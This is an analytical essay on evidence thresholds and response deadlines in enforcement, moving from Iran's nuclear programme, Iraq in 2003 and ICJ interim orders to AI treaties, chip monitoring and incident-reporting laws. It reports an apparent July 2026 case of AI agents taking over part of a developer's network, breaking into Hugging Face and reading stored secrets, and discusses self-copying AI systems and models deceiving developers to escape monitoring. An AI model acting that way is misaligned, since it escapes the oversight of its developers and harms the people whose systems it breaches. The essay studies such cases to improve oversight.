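The disagreement was about Iran's intentions, since hardly anyone disputed how much uranium it had. In March, US intelligence agencies had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Israel's government claimed that Iran had taken secret steps towards a weapon and could have one within months. President Trump sided with Israel against his own agencies. A few days into the war, Grossi said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

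How urgent the case looked depended on when the harm would become irreversible. If the harm became irreversible once Iran had enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, that point was less than a week away after Iran decided to produce it, and outsiders might never have seen the decision. Iran could then have hidden the material where nobody was sure of finding it. If the harm became irreversible only once Iran had a bomb it could deliver, US officials reportedly thought that was up to three years away. The first view favours striking before there is proof of intent. The second left plenty of time to negotiate, though the uranium would have become harder to find each month.

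### Seventeen months without inspectors

The strikes also ended most of the monitoring. On 12 June, Iran had told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there the next day. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that the bombing prevented the visit and that the Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

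In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for restoring inspections. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. Radio Farda reported the vote as 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions. A second war began on 28 February 2026. The most intense fighting ended in April, but JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that American and Iranian forces were still exchanging attacks in mid-November.

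In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). On 13 November the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that it still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's goal was to detect any diversion of such material within one month, but its inspectors had been unable to check the stock for 17 months.

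Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that being unable to rule out a diversion is not evidence of one. The strikes have also made a refusal to admit inspectors much less informative. A refusal is normally suspicious, and the Glossary lists it as a possible anomaly, but an innocent state may now refuse because it fears more bombing. Suppose the initial probability that a state is guilty is 50 per cent, and a guilty state refuses 95 per cent of the time. If an innocent state refuses only 10 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the probability of guilt to about 90 per cent. If fear of bombing leads an innocent state to refuse 80 per cent of the time, a refusal raises it only to about 54 per cent.

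Each side now wants the other to move first. The United States, France, Germany and Britain demand immediate access for inspectors, while Iran, Russia and China want an end to attacks and credible guarantees against new ones (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026). Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Other governments may conclude that inspectors' findings can lead to strikes, and may be less willing to let inspectors in.

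The strikes probably lengthened Iran's breakout time by wrecking its enrichment plants. Iran's foreign minister said in November 2025 that no enrichment was taking place because of the damage. But nobody outside Iran can measure how much time the strikes added, and inspectors who return will find it hard to make up for the gap in monitoring. The continuous record is lost once seals are broken or cameras are gone, according to a Georgia Tech explainer.

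### Iraq in 2003

The United States went to war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist, whereas inspectors had measured Iran's uranium before anyone bombed it.

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its nuclear programme. Vice President Dick Cheney had already told the public there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March 2003. Investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. In 2005 a presidential commission said the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

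The nuclear deadline did not force this decision, because the evidence could have arrived in time. The agencies had only moderate confidence in their forecast that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon between 2007 and 2009, and even the earliest of those dates was almost four years away. UN inspectors had been back in the country since November. On 7 March the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not years. The IAEA's director general reported the same day that there was no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, so the evidence already weighed against a breach.

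Supporters of the war had reasons not to wait. They believed Iraq already had chemical and biological weapons, and Iraq had readmitted inspectors only under the threat of invasion. Keeping a huge army in the region through the summer to maintain that threat would have been expensive and difficult. Any escalation ladder that relies on the threat of force has this problem, but keeping the army there for a few more months would have cost far less than the war did.

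The evidence looked stronger than it was partly because many reports were not independent of one another. A single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, was the source of most of the claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Four independent reports that each triple the odds raise a 50 per cent suspicion to about 99 per cent, but four reports that all come from one man raise it only to 75 per cent.

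The agencies also stated with high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programmes. Once analysts assume this, finding nothing hardly lowers their confidence that the programmes exist. The agencies had some excuse, because they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before 1991, but correcting for that mistake helped lead them to overestimate it later.

The war killed about 4,500 American troops, and violence killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians over the following decade. The harm from the false alarm (F in the threshold formula) includes these deaths, but the false alarm also made later warnings less credible. Brad Roberts noted in 2001 that many allies already considered the United States unreliable in confirming and sharing evidence of violations, and that some governments found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it. Iraq gave those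 governments a very good argument for disputing later evidence.

A mistaken inspection would have wasted some time and annoyed the Iraqi government. The United States could have ended the inspection in a day, but nobody could reverse the invasion after learning that the evidence was wrong.

### What carries over to AI

Nuclear inspectors look for the gap that diverted material leaves. If a plant received 100 kg of plutonium and has 92 kg left, 8 kg is unaccounted for. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so counting files would not reveal the theft.

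Computer chips are a better match for plutonium than data or algorithms are. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that advanced AI chips are fairly specialised and take up a lot of space, while data and algorithms have a small physical footprint. A large hidden data centre should be easier to find than a hidden enrichment plant. Cochran cites an estimate that a plant making a bomb's worth of uranium a year could fit in about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts. Ten thousand leading AI chips draw more than 100 times as much power.

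The rule on "purposes unknown" could also apply to AI. A treaty could make it a breach for a company to be unable to account for several thousand chips within a week, without requiring inspectors to prove how the chips were used. Honest companies also lose track of equipment, so the first response should be a request for records.

Baker and colleagues suggest several responses to ambiguous findings, starting with requests for clarification and closer investigation. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that some or all of a party's AI data centres shut down while they investigate. Unlike the bombing of an enrichment plant, a shutdown can be reversed if the suspicion was wrong, but it could be very expensive and would not affect undeclared chips.

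The most useful lesson from the 2015 deal is to set limits based on how quickly governments can respond. Some draft AI treaties that borrow from safeguards may need to do the same. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 600,000 chip-months, the work that 600,000 chips do in a month. If governments need one month to detect the run and three to respond, no party should have more than 150,000 chips outside continuous monitoring, because that many chips would take four months to complete it.

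But a limit of 150,000 chips would soon be out of date. The Agency has used 8 kg of plutonium as its threshold for almost half a century, because the physics of a bomb does not change. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for the forbidden run by two-thirds each year, the chip limit would have to fall to 50,000 after one year and about 17,000 after two. Inspectors would have to know about those algorithms to set the right limit, but developers have good reasons to keep them secret.

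A limit on chips also works only before training is complete, because a finished model can run on far fewer.

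## Interim court orders

Courts regularly act before they know who is right. If a company is about to publish a rival's trade secrets, the secrets would be public before a full trial ended. A judge can therefore, on much weaker evidence than a final judgment needs, order the company not to publish them until the trial.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, calls its interim orders provisional measures. *The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) lists five conditions that a state requesting them must usually meet. The court must appear to have jurisdiction. The rights the state claims must be plausible, and the measures it wants must be linked to those rights. There must be a risk of harm that no final judgment could repair, and that risk must be real and imminent.

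A state requesting an interim order does not have to prove that anyone has broken the law. In January 2020 the ICJ ordered Myanmar to prevent acts of genocide against its Rohingya minority. Judge ad hoc Kress called the plausibility standard "low" but still hesitated over whether the evidence of intent met it (*Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress*). The final judgment came almost seven years later, in November 2026. The judges found by nine votes to six that an intent to destroy was "the only reasonable inference" from the evidence, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* reports that the dissenters doubted that the evidence met the required standard.

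The urgency requirement is much like the timing condition. In 1991 Finland asked the court to stop Denmark from building a bridge that would trap tall oil rigs in the Baltic. The judges refused because the bridge would not block any rigs before the end of 1994, and they expected to issue their final ruling by then.

### LaGrand: an order in less than a day

Arizona sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death in 1984 for a murder during an attempted bank robbery. The authorities had violated a treaty by not telling them that they could contact the German consulate. The United States admitted this breach, so attribution was not the obstacle.

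The ICJ's judgment (2001) gives these dates. Arizona's supreme court set the execution dates on 15 January 1999, and Germany says it learned of them four days later. German ministers and the chancellor wrote letters opposing the death penalty, but none mentioned the consulate until 22 February. Arizona executed Karl on 24 February. Germany applied to the ICJ at 7.30 p.m. Hague time on 2 March, the day before Walter's execution. On 3 March the judges ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep him alive until they had decided the case. Arizona executed him later that day.

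The judges decided about as fast as they could, but the response lag also includes the time an order needs to take effect, and their order never took effect. The State Department only forwarded it to Arizona's governor, who had already rejected her clemency board's advice to allow a 60-day reprieve. That reprieve would have added about 1 per cent to the 17 years since the brothers' arrest. The US Solicitor General told the Supreme Court that the order was not binding, and the Supreme Court dismissed Germany's request for a stay, partly because it came so late.

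Germany could have applied six weeks earlier. It told the court that it had learned only a week before applying that Arizona officials had known the brothers' nationality since 1982. This discovery strengthened its case, but the admitted breach alone was probably enough for an interim order.

In June 2001 the ICJ held for the first time that its provisional measures are legally binding. It also held that the United States had breached the measure in this case. The court's summary, *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America) (Merits)* (2001), notes that American officials had been under great time pressure and that Germany had not asked for compensation.

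More time and a clearly binding order might not have saved him either. On 16 July 2008 the ICJ ordered the United States not to execute José Medellín, a Mexican who had also been denied contact with his consulate. Texas executed him 20 days later. In March 2008 the US Supreme Court had ruled that an earlier ICJ judgment covering his case did not bind Texas's courts unless Congress passed a law implementing it.

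A treaty body that orders a pause in AI training would face the same problem if its order bound only a government. The data centre staff who have to stop the computers will follow national law. Before an emergency, governments would therefore need to make such orders enforceable against data centre operators, perhaps as a condition of their licences.

### Two recent orders

| Case | Request | Order | Expected harm | What happened |
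|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaGrand | 2 March 1999 | 3 March 1999 | 3 March 1999 | Arizona executed him |
| Medellín | 5 June 2008 | 16 July 2008 | 5 August 2008 | Texas executed him |
| Myanmar | 11 November 2019 | 23 January 2020 | Already under way | Myanmar failed to preserve evidence |
| Venezuela | 6 March 2025 | 1 May 2025 | 25 May 2025 | Venezuela held the vote |

The order against Myanmar came more than two years after the army's campaign of August 2017, which drove over 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. It could protect only those who remained. It also required Myanmar to preserve evidence, and in November 2026 the judges found that Myanmar had violated this requirement, according to *ICJ*, a page by the IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar. They still found that genocide had occurred, partly because the IIMM had gathered witness statements that Myanmar could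 not interfere with.

Venezuela claims the Essequibo, a region that makes up about two thirds of Guyana. In 2025 it planned to elect a governor and a legislative council for the region. Twenty-four days before the vote, the ICJ ordered Venezuela not to hold it, by 12 votes to three (Demerara Waves, 2025). Venezuela rejected the order and elected a governor anyway. The order covered elections "in the territory in dispute", but Venezuela held the vote on its own side of the border, so it is arguable whether it broke the order. The practical harm was small because Guyana still controls the region. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 the court had not given a final judgment and Venezuela still refused to accept its authority.

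The judges do little to enforce their interim orders. Magliveras (2025) concludes from the Guyana case that they will not take up a breach unless a party complains. According to Human Rights Watch, the UN Security Council can enforce final judgments but has never done so. Since December 2025, the court's rules have made the parties' compliance reports public, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Provisional Measures*.

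Apart from LaGrand, these orders took 41 to 73 days, so all three would have missed the 37-day deadline for stopping an AI system whose copies double every four days.

Making interim orders binding may also make judges more careful about granting them. Saengkrai and Yüksel find that since LaGrand in 2001, states have asked for more measures, while the court has granted fewer requests in full. In cases without armed conflict or a threat to life, it has granted markedly fewer requests. The study can't prove that LaGrand caused these changes, but a body with the power to pause AI projects should expect something similar. Companies would ask it to pause their competitors, and it would respond by demanding more evidence, which takes time.

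### The judge's formula

American courts call an interim order of this kind a preliminary injunction. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute over a contract to distribute surgical staplers, Judge Richard Posner wrote the test as a formula. The court should grant the injunction if

P × H(applicant) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

P is the probability that the applicant will win at trial. H(applicant) is the harm the applicant suffers if the judge wrongly refuses, and H(defendant) is the harm the defendant suffers if the judge wrongly grants. Rearranged, the formula becomes

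P > H(defendant) / (H(defendant) + H(applicant))

This is the threshold F / (F + L) from the worked example, where F, the harm from a false alarm, is the defendant's harm, and L, the loss from a missed breach, is the applicant's.

Posner counted only irreparable harm, which the final judgment cannot put right. If a company could be paid for its losses after the trial, there would be little reason to stop anyone beforehand. He presented the formula as an aid to applying the existing legal test, but a dissenting judge complained that it would leave judges without the discretion they need.

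The US Supreme Court later set a stricter standard for irreparable harm. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it could injure whales. Lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm because the groups had a strong case. The Supreme Court said such harm must be "likely".

That wording would rule out many of the early steps a confidence ladder needs. If "likely" means more than 50 per cent, a judge would have to refuse a pause at 20 per cent confidence, however terrible the possible harm. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent for a sliding scale, on which courts sometimes accept a lower likelihood of harm when the applicant is very likely to win, but that would not help a coalition whose evidence of a breach is still weak. The ICJ's phrase, a "real and imminent" risk, leaves more room for early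 action. One advantage of the stricter rule is that applicants can't win just by describing a catastrophe, as they could under the formula.

### Protecting a defendant who did nothing wrong

Interim orders do less damage when they end soon. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the defendant, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. In the worked example, a pause does 5 units of harm a day to an innocent company, and a missed breach does 100. At the alarm's 20 per cent confidence, the formula allows a pause of up to five days, or 25 units of harm. If investigators have found nothing by then, the company should be free to continue. Engineers can save a training run and resume it later, so five days would do little technical damage. A pause on a model already in public use is harder to undo, because some customers will switch to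 a competitor and stay there.

A temporary order can become permanent in practice unless a full hearing follows promptly, and the ICJ is too slow to be a good model. South Africa brought its genocide case against Israel in December 2023, and Israel's last written pleading is due in May 2029. Three interim orders remain in force, according to allAfrica's *Presidency Notes Latest ICJ Order in South Africa's Genocide Case Against Israel*. An AI model would be obsolete long before such a case ended. A party that has won an interim order also has little reason to hurry, so an AI pause should lapse unless the accuser presents its evidence by a fixed date. That deadline should be extended for as long as the company refuses access, because a guilty company could otherwise wait it out by withholding its logs.

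American courts also usually require the applicant to post a bond, a sum that compensates the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong. The federal government is exempt. Suppose a company has to leave 100,000 chips idle for 14 days, and each would rent for $2 an hour. The bond would have to be about $67 million to cover the lost rent, not counting lost customers.

A bond makes an honest applicant do the judge's calculation before applying. If it puts up 10 for a two-day pause and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a breach, it expects to prevent a loss of 5 and pay out 9.5, so it does not apply. But a rival that gains 30 from seeing a competitor stopped would still apply, and only a bond above about 37 would deter it. A bond of 37 would also deter an honest applicant who is 20 per cent confident of a breach, since it would expect to prevent a loss of 20 and pay about 30. Judges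 would therefore still have to look at the evidence and at who was applying.

Large bonds would also exclude poor countries. The Gambia, which brought the case against Myanmar, is one of the poorest countries in Africa. Instead, a common fund financed by all treaty members could compensate wrongly paused companies. At 20 per cent confidence, the fund would pay out 40 for every real breach the coalition paused, which is reasonable if the pause prevents a loss of 100. States would be harder to compensate than companies. A government ordered to pause a military AI project would have to reveal what the project was worth, and most would rather forgo compensation.

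### Can anyone give back a lost lead?

A company racing to build the most capable AI could object that a court-ordered pause is irreversible. The company can restart its computers and be compensated, but nobody can restore the lead it lost while its rivals kept working. If being first matters enormously, a wrongful pause could do permanent harm, and the case for acting on weak evidence would fail.

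How much this matters depends on the length of the pause and the size of the lead. Suppose being first is worth 500 to a company, and it loses that amount if the pause is longer than its lead. Suppose also that its lead is equally likely to be any length up to a maximum. The table shows how confident the coalition must be before pausing the company, if a missed breach again means a loss of 100.

| Length of pause | No race | Lead of up to 26 weeks | Lead of up to 4 weeks |
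|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 9% | 13% | 31% |
| 14 days | 41% | 52% | 76% |

The objection hardly changes the case for a two-day pause when the lead is comfortable, but in a close race it is strong enough to rule out even that pause at 20 per cent confidence.

These thresholds include the lost lead as a loss to the world, but a rival gains most of what the paused company loses. The world is worse off only if the rival is more reckless or would use its lead to harm others. The government whose company has to stop will still count the whole 500 as a loss, and it may be the only authority able to enforce the order, as Arizona's governor was in 1999.

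One remedy is for the court to pause the suspect's rivals too. In 2023 the ICJ told both Guyana and Venezuela to avoid anything that might aggravate their dispute (quoted in the summary of a later order, ICJ 2025). If the suspect has one close rival and both stop for two days, neither gains on the other. The rival loses 10 whether or not the suspicion is right, so the court needs 18 per cent confidence to justify the joint pause, just below what the alarm provides. With three close rivals it needs 36 per cent, and pausing the suspect alone becomes easier to justify. The order would not restrain a rival whose government had not joined the treaty.

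A narrower order can sometimes avoid the problem. If a model is suspected of copying itself, the coalition could block outgoing data and preserve the logs while the company continues training its next model. The company would lose little or none of its lead. But if the suspected breach is the training run itself, preventing the harm requires stopping the run, and the objection still mostly applies.

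## Deadlines in AI laws and draft treaties

Drafters of a law or treaty have to set deadlines before anyone knows how fast a breach will unfold, whereas a judge can choose the length of a pause once a case arrives.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with such deadlines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and they accept that no government is ready to sign. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would do the daily work.

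| Step | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge another state's concern | 36 hours | The accused state |
| Clarify the matter | 5 days | The accused state |
| Approve an inspection | None | The Council, by consensus |
| Open the suspected site | 24 hours after approval | The host state |
| Call for sanctions | None | The Council, by consensus |
| Take "Protective Actions", up to military force | None | Any state that decides to act |
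| Review those actions afterwards | None | The Council, by consensus |

The clarification procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply. Scher and colleagues halved this to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they admit that even that may be too long. They hope the procedure is fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they use force. Shortening the limit further would probably require the Council to amend the treaty, because the dispute article is not among the articles whose details the technical body may adjust.

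### Is six days fast enough?

If the Council approves an inspection the moment the five days run out, inspectors enter the site on day six. Whether that is soon enough depends on how many chips the site has. The draft measures computing power in Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 1,000 H100s would need 29 days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations, 10,000 would need about three days, and 100,000 would need seven hours. Inspectors would reach the smallest site about three weeks before it hit the limit, but by the time they reached the largest, its owner would already have done about 20 times the permitted amount of training.

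Crossing the limit does not make the harm irreversible. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it below the level at which they expect models to become dangerous, which leaves time to respond, as the long breakout time did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. That margin would shrink if algorithms kept improving despite the draft's ban on the relevant research. At the rate they cite, the computing needed for a given result would fall by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier example of a chip limit, so a cheat could achieve in five days next year what takes 15 days now.

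The 24 hours before the site opens are also risky. Officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, but this would not stop a guilty operator from deleting logs or sending files out by cable. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can carry 10.8 terabytes in that time, enough for two copies of a five-terabyte model. The Council could prevent such transfers by ordering the site to cut its outgoing connections as soon as the Council approves the inspection, though a mistaken order would put an innocent data centre offline for a day.

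### The July 2026 dates

The draft's procedure would not have applied to the July break-in, because the draft is about superintelligence and Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies. But states could use the same timetable for a red line against AI intrusions. Suppose the victim had been in another country and its government had sent the United States a notice at noon on one of three dates.

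| Notice sent | Acknowledgement due by the end of | Clarification due | What OpenAI knew by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents | 14 July | 18 July | Nothing of its link to the break-in |
| 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | 17 July | 21 July | It had made the connection the day before |
| 20 July, when the two companies compared credentials | 21 July | 25 July | It had already gone public |

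The first two notices could not have been sent, because nobody knew that the United States was the country to ask. The 36 hours begin when one government names another, so the procedure depends on an attribution that nobody had. Faster analysis would not have been enough, since Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days and still did not know which model was responsible.

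A lucky guess on 13 July might have led to an honest but false denial. On 18 July, American officials could have asked OpenAI, been told that it knew of no such attack, and passed this on. The victim's government would have learned almost nothing from the denial, because an innocent developer would have given the same answer. If the Council had then approved an inspection at once, inspectors would have entered OpenAI at noon on 19 July, about two and a half hours before the agents read 956 stored secrets there.

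Five days is also too short for a full explanation. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part on 21 July and promised a technical report in the following weeks. By 29 July it had still not given Fortune key dates. It published the report on 26 August, 37 days after it had made the connection. A treaty could require a short first answer and a full account later.

It could also let the victim's government give notice without accusing anyone. The government would send the stolen credentials and network names to every member state, and each would have to make its developers search their records within, say, 48 hours. The draft comes close, since the Council may request information from any state when considering a suspected site. But both Council members would have to agree to the request, and the states that receive it have no deadline for answering.

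### The suspect's veto

The draft requires consensus to approve an inspection. If the suspected site is in the United States or China, the government under suspicion has a vote and can block the inspection. If it does, the response lag is infinite, and the timing condition fails even if the accuser had proof on the first day.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model their inspections, has the opposite default. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours, so the suspected state cannot block it alone. But no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

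The draft requires consensus as a political concession. It is worthless without the United States and China, and neither would easily let a majority of other states send inspectors into its military data centres. Removing the suspect's vote would not work with only two members, because the accuser would then decide alone and could use inspections to spy. The draft's limit of 20 inspections a year in any one country would restrain this only a little. A larger council that excluded the suspect and decided by majority would be fairer. Adding members while keeping the consensus rule would make matters worse, because more justified inspections would be blocked. If each member independently supports nine justified inspections in ten, two members approve 81 per cent of them and five approve only 59 per cent.

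Even without inspections, the draft would give the two powers everything the technical body learns, unfiltered, and let them run their own intelligence operations. This information may be enough to make one of them confident of a breach, but it is much harder to show the evidence to anyone else.

### Force on "credible evidence"

Under the draft, inspections require "credible information" of dangerous AI activity, and Protective Actions require "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is breaking the rules or is about to. The draft sets no confidence level for either standard, even though a Protective Action can mean sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips or bombing a data centre.

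In the earlier example of a cyberattack on a rival's project, the confidence needed was 24 or 64 per cent, depending on the risk of war. A government could call the evidence credible at either level. The draft requires force to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, which implies stronger evidence for more severe measures. But the state that wants to act decides whether those conditions are met.

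Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council are supposed to come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". If a large data centre can reach the training limit in seven hours, nearly every serious suspicion is time-sensitive, so the exception could cover most of the cases that matter.

The draft's voting rules make this worse because they make it easier to use force than to inspect. An inspection needs the consent of both Council members, but a state can use force without anyone's consent. A government that loses the vote on an inspection can therefore go straight to an attack.

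Scher and colleagues would reply that no treaty can stop a state from acting in what it regards as self-defence. They think it better for the treaty to acknowledge this, so that potential violators know what to expect and the treaty can limit how states use force. The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not annex territory. Other members agree not to retaliate against a measured action. This promise is meant to reduce the risk of war, but a nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed might well ignore it.

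The Council reviews each action afterwards, with no deadline. Since its decisions need consensus, the United States or China could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The draft also provides no compensation for a state attacked by mistake.

### Steps that need no accusation

Other parts of the draft allow action much sooner. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. The technical body can also take two steps without finding that anyone has broken the rules. It can pause an approved training run if the model shows worrying abilities, and it can require the owner to switch off chips whenever it cannot be sufficiently sure that they are not doing forbidden work.

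At the rent assumed earlier, switching off 100,000 chips costs about $4.8 million a day. That could be reasonable for a few days on weak evidence, but the draft sets no end date for either step.

The draft treaty handles one other emergency power better. The head of the technical body can tighten the training limits immediately when delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The same rule would suit pauses, perhaps with a shorter period. Because the Council needs consensus, the restriction would end if the two powers disagreed, which would protect the accused. But either power can also veto the technical body's decisions, so a guilty government might block the pause as easily as the inspection.

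### How soon must a company report?

Existing laws require much less than the draft treaty. The developer must report an incident to an authority, which then decides what to do.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

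The table applies these limits to the two moments when OpenAI may have discovered the incident, ignoring for now whether it would have qualified. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

| Rule | Limit | Due if discovered on 27 June | Due if discovered on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, imminent danger | 24 hours | 28 June | 21 July |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July |
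| EU Code, cyberattacks and stolen weights | 5 days | 2 July | 25 July |
| California, other incidents | 15 days | 12 July | 4 August |

If these limits had run from 20 July, they would not have made much difference, because OpenAI made the incident public the next day. If they had run from 27 June, when OpenAI staff traced a takeover inside the company's own network to the agents, a 72-hour limit would have required a report to officials by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. California's 15-day limit would have ended on 12 July, the day after the break-in.

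But the June takeover probably did not qualify as a reportable incident in California. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains that a loss of control counts under SB 53 only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to stolen weights, so a developer would not have to report the theft of even the most dangerous model under that clause until someone was hurt. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring. It does not require an injury, but the deception must materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. A dispute over whether this clause applied to the takeover could have lasted longer than the 15 days allowed for reporting.

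The EU Code is stricter because, according to Gomez and colleagues, its five-day limit applies once a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model helped cause a serious cybersecurity breach. The company can therefore report at low confidence and correct the report later.

All of these reporting periods start when the developer finds out, which may be late. Suppose a company takes ten days to notice a self-copying system, the median for ordinary intrusions. California's 15-day limit would then require a report by day 25. In the earlier model of an outbreak, that is soon enough if copies double every four days, because the authorities have until day 37 to act. If copies double every two days, the authorities have only until day 16, so the report could come too late. A 72-hour limit would require the report by day 13, leaving them three days. If copies double daily, the time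 to act runs out on day seven, before the company notices the system.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Gomez and colleagues tested their escalation criteria on ten documented AI incidents and variants of them. They found that rules requiring confirmed harm work badly for stolen weights and for AI help with biological or chemical weapons. A developer can see the theft but not what the thief does next, so it may never be able to confirm the harm. Gomez and Machado write in a summary of the work, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, that the chance to intervene may have gone by the time harm is confirmed. Ten incidents are too few to show how often this would happen, but the argument is still persuasive because it follows from the limits on what a developer can see.

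Their list of immediate triggers follows the World Health Organization's rule for four diseases that members must always report: smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new types of human influenza. For other outbreaks, officials answer four questions about how serious, unusual and likely to spread the event is, and must notify the WHO if at least two answers are "yes". They have 24 hours after assessing the event to do so, even if they don't know its cause.

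The staged reporting in European cybersecurity law is also worth copying. Companies in essential sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month, so they have no reason to delay the warning until they are sure of the details. After a breach of an AI red line, a developer might first report only that somebody has copied the model's weights, then identify the thief in the final report.

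Early reports will often be wrong. Officials might spend a few days reading a false one, but missing the theft of a model that could help someone build a weapon would be much worse. Leaks would do more damage, because a company could lose customers and investors over a theft that never happened, so the first report should be confidential.

A strict deadline does not guarantee a prompt report. On 1 January 2020, the WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. China supplied information two days later, although the rules call for at least a first reply within 24 hours.

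### Exchanging data within 48 hours

A report to one government may not reach the others. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes a network of national AI safety institutes, including China's counterpart, required to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crosses a border. Governments would also sign notification agreements, similar to nuclear hotlines, that set a minimum response every member could carry out under its existing laws. According to the article, such agreements could start working within months, whereas a new international agency might take a decade.

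The proposal responds to an incident that began in December 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok generated thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including minors, without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain opened an investigation and French authorities raided the offices of X, the social network where it runs. xAI blocked such images only in countries where they were illegal. Everyone knew whose chatbot it was, and governments had enough data to react within days, but they could not agree on a common response. The minimum response in the notification agreements addresses that problem more directly than the data exchange does.

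The exchange might have helped more in July 2026, when two companies each held half the evidence. Suppose OpenAI had reported the June takeover to its national institute, with the network name of the service involved, and Hugging Face had reported the same name on 13 July. If the institutes had shared both reports within 48 hours, someone could have matched them by 15 July, five days before the companies did. Attribution would have taken four days from the break-in instead of nine. That would still have been too late to protect Hugging Face's secrets, but early enough to stop the agents from reading OpenAI's.

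This works only if both halves exist and both sides report them. A thief running a stolen model on private computers would not report it. Gomez and colleagues point out that some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any AI developer's systems, and only intelligence services, journalists and people monitoring the media found them. The exchange would also not establish whether a government ordered an attack. Because it starts only when harm crosses a border, it has the same weakness as other rules triggered by harm.

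Sharing evidence widely increases the risk of a leak. If each of eight institutes has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one will leak it is 15 per cent. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing hashes of credentials and network names, which can be checked for matches without revealing the originals.

### Verification built into chips

Governments could save more time by checking compliance continuously, so that evidence is available before anyone complains. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on this idea, describe AI chips with a secure extra processor that can prove what the chip has been computing. A tamper-resistant case would protect it. They argue that if such checks ran almost in real time, a state that broke an agreement would have to complete its decisive move "perhaps in a matter of hours", before others could respond. As of April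 2025, they did not think such a fast move was plausible.

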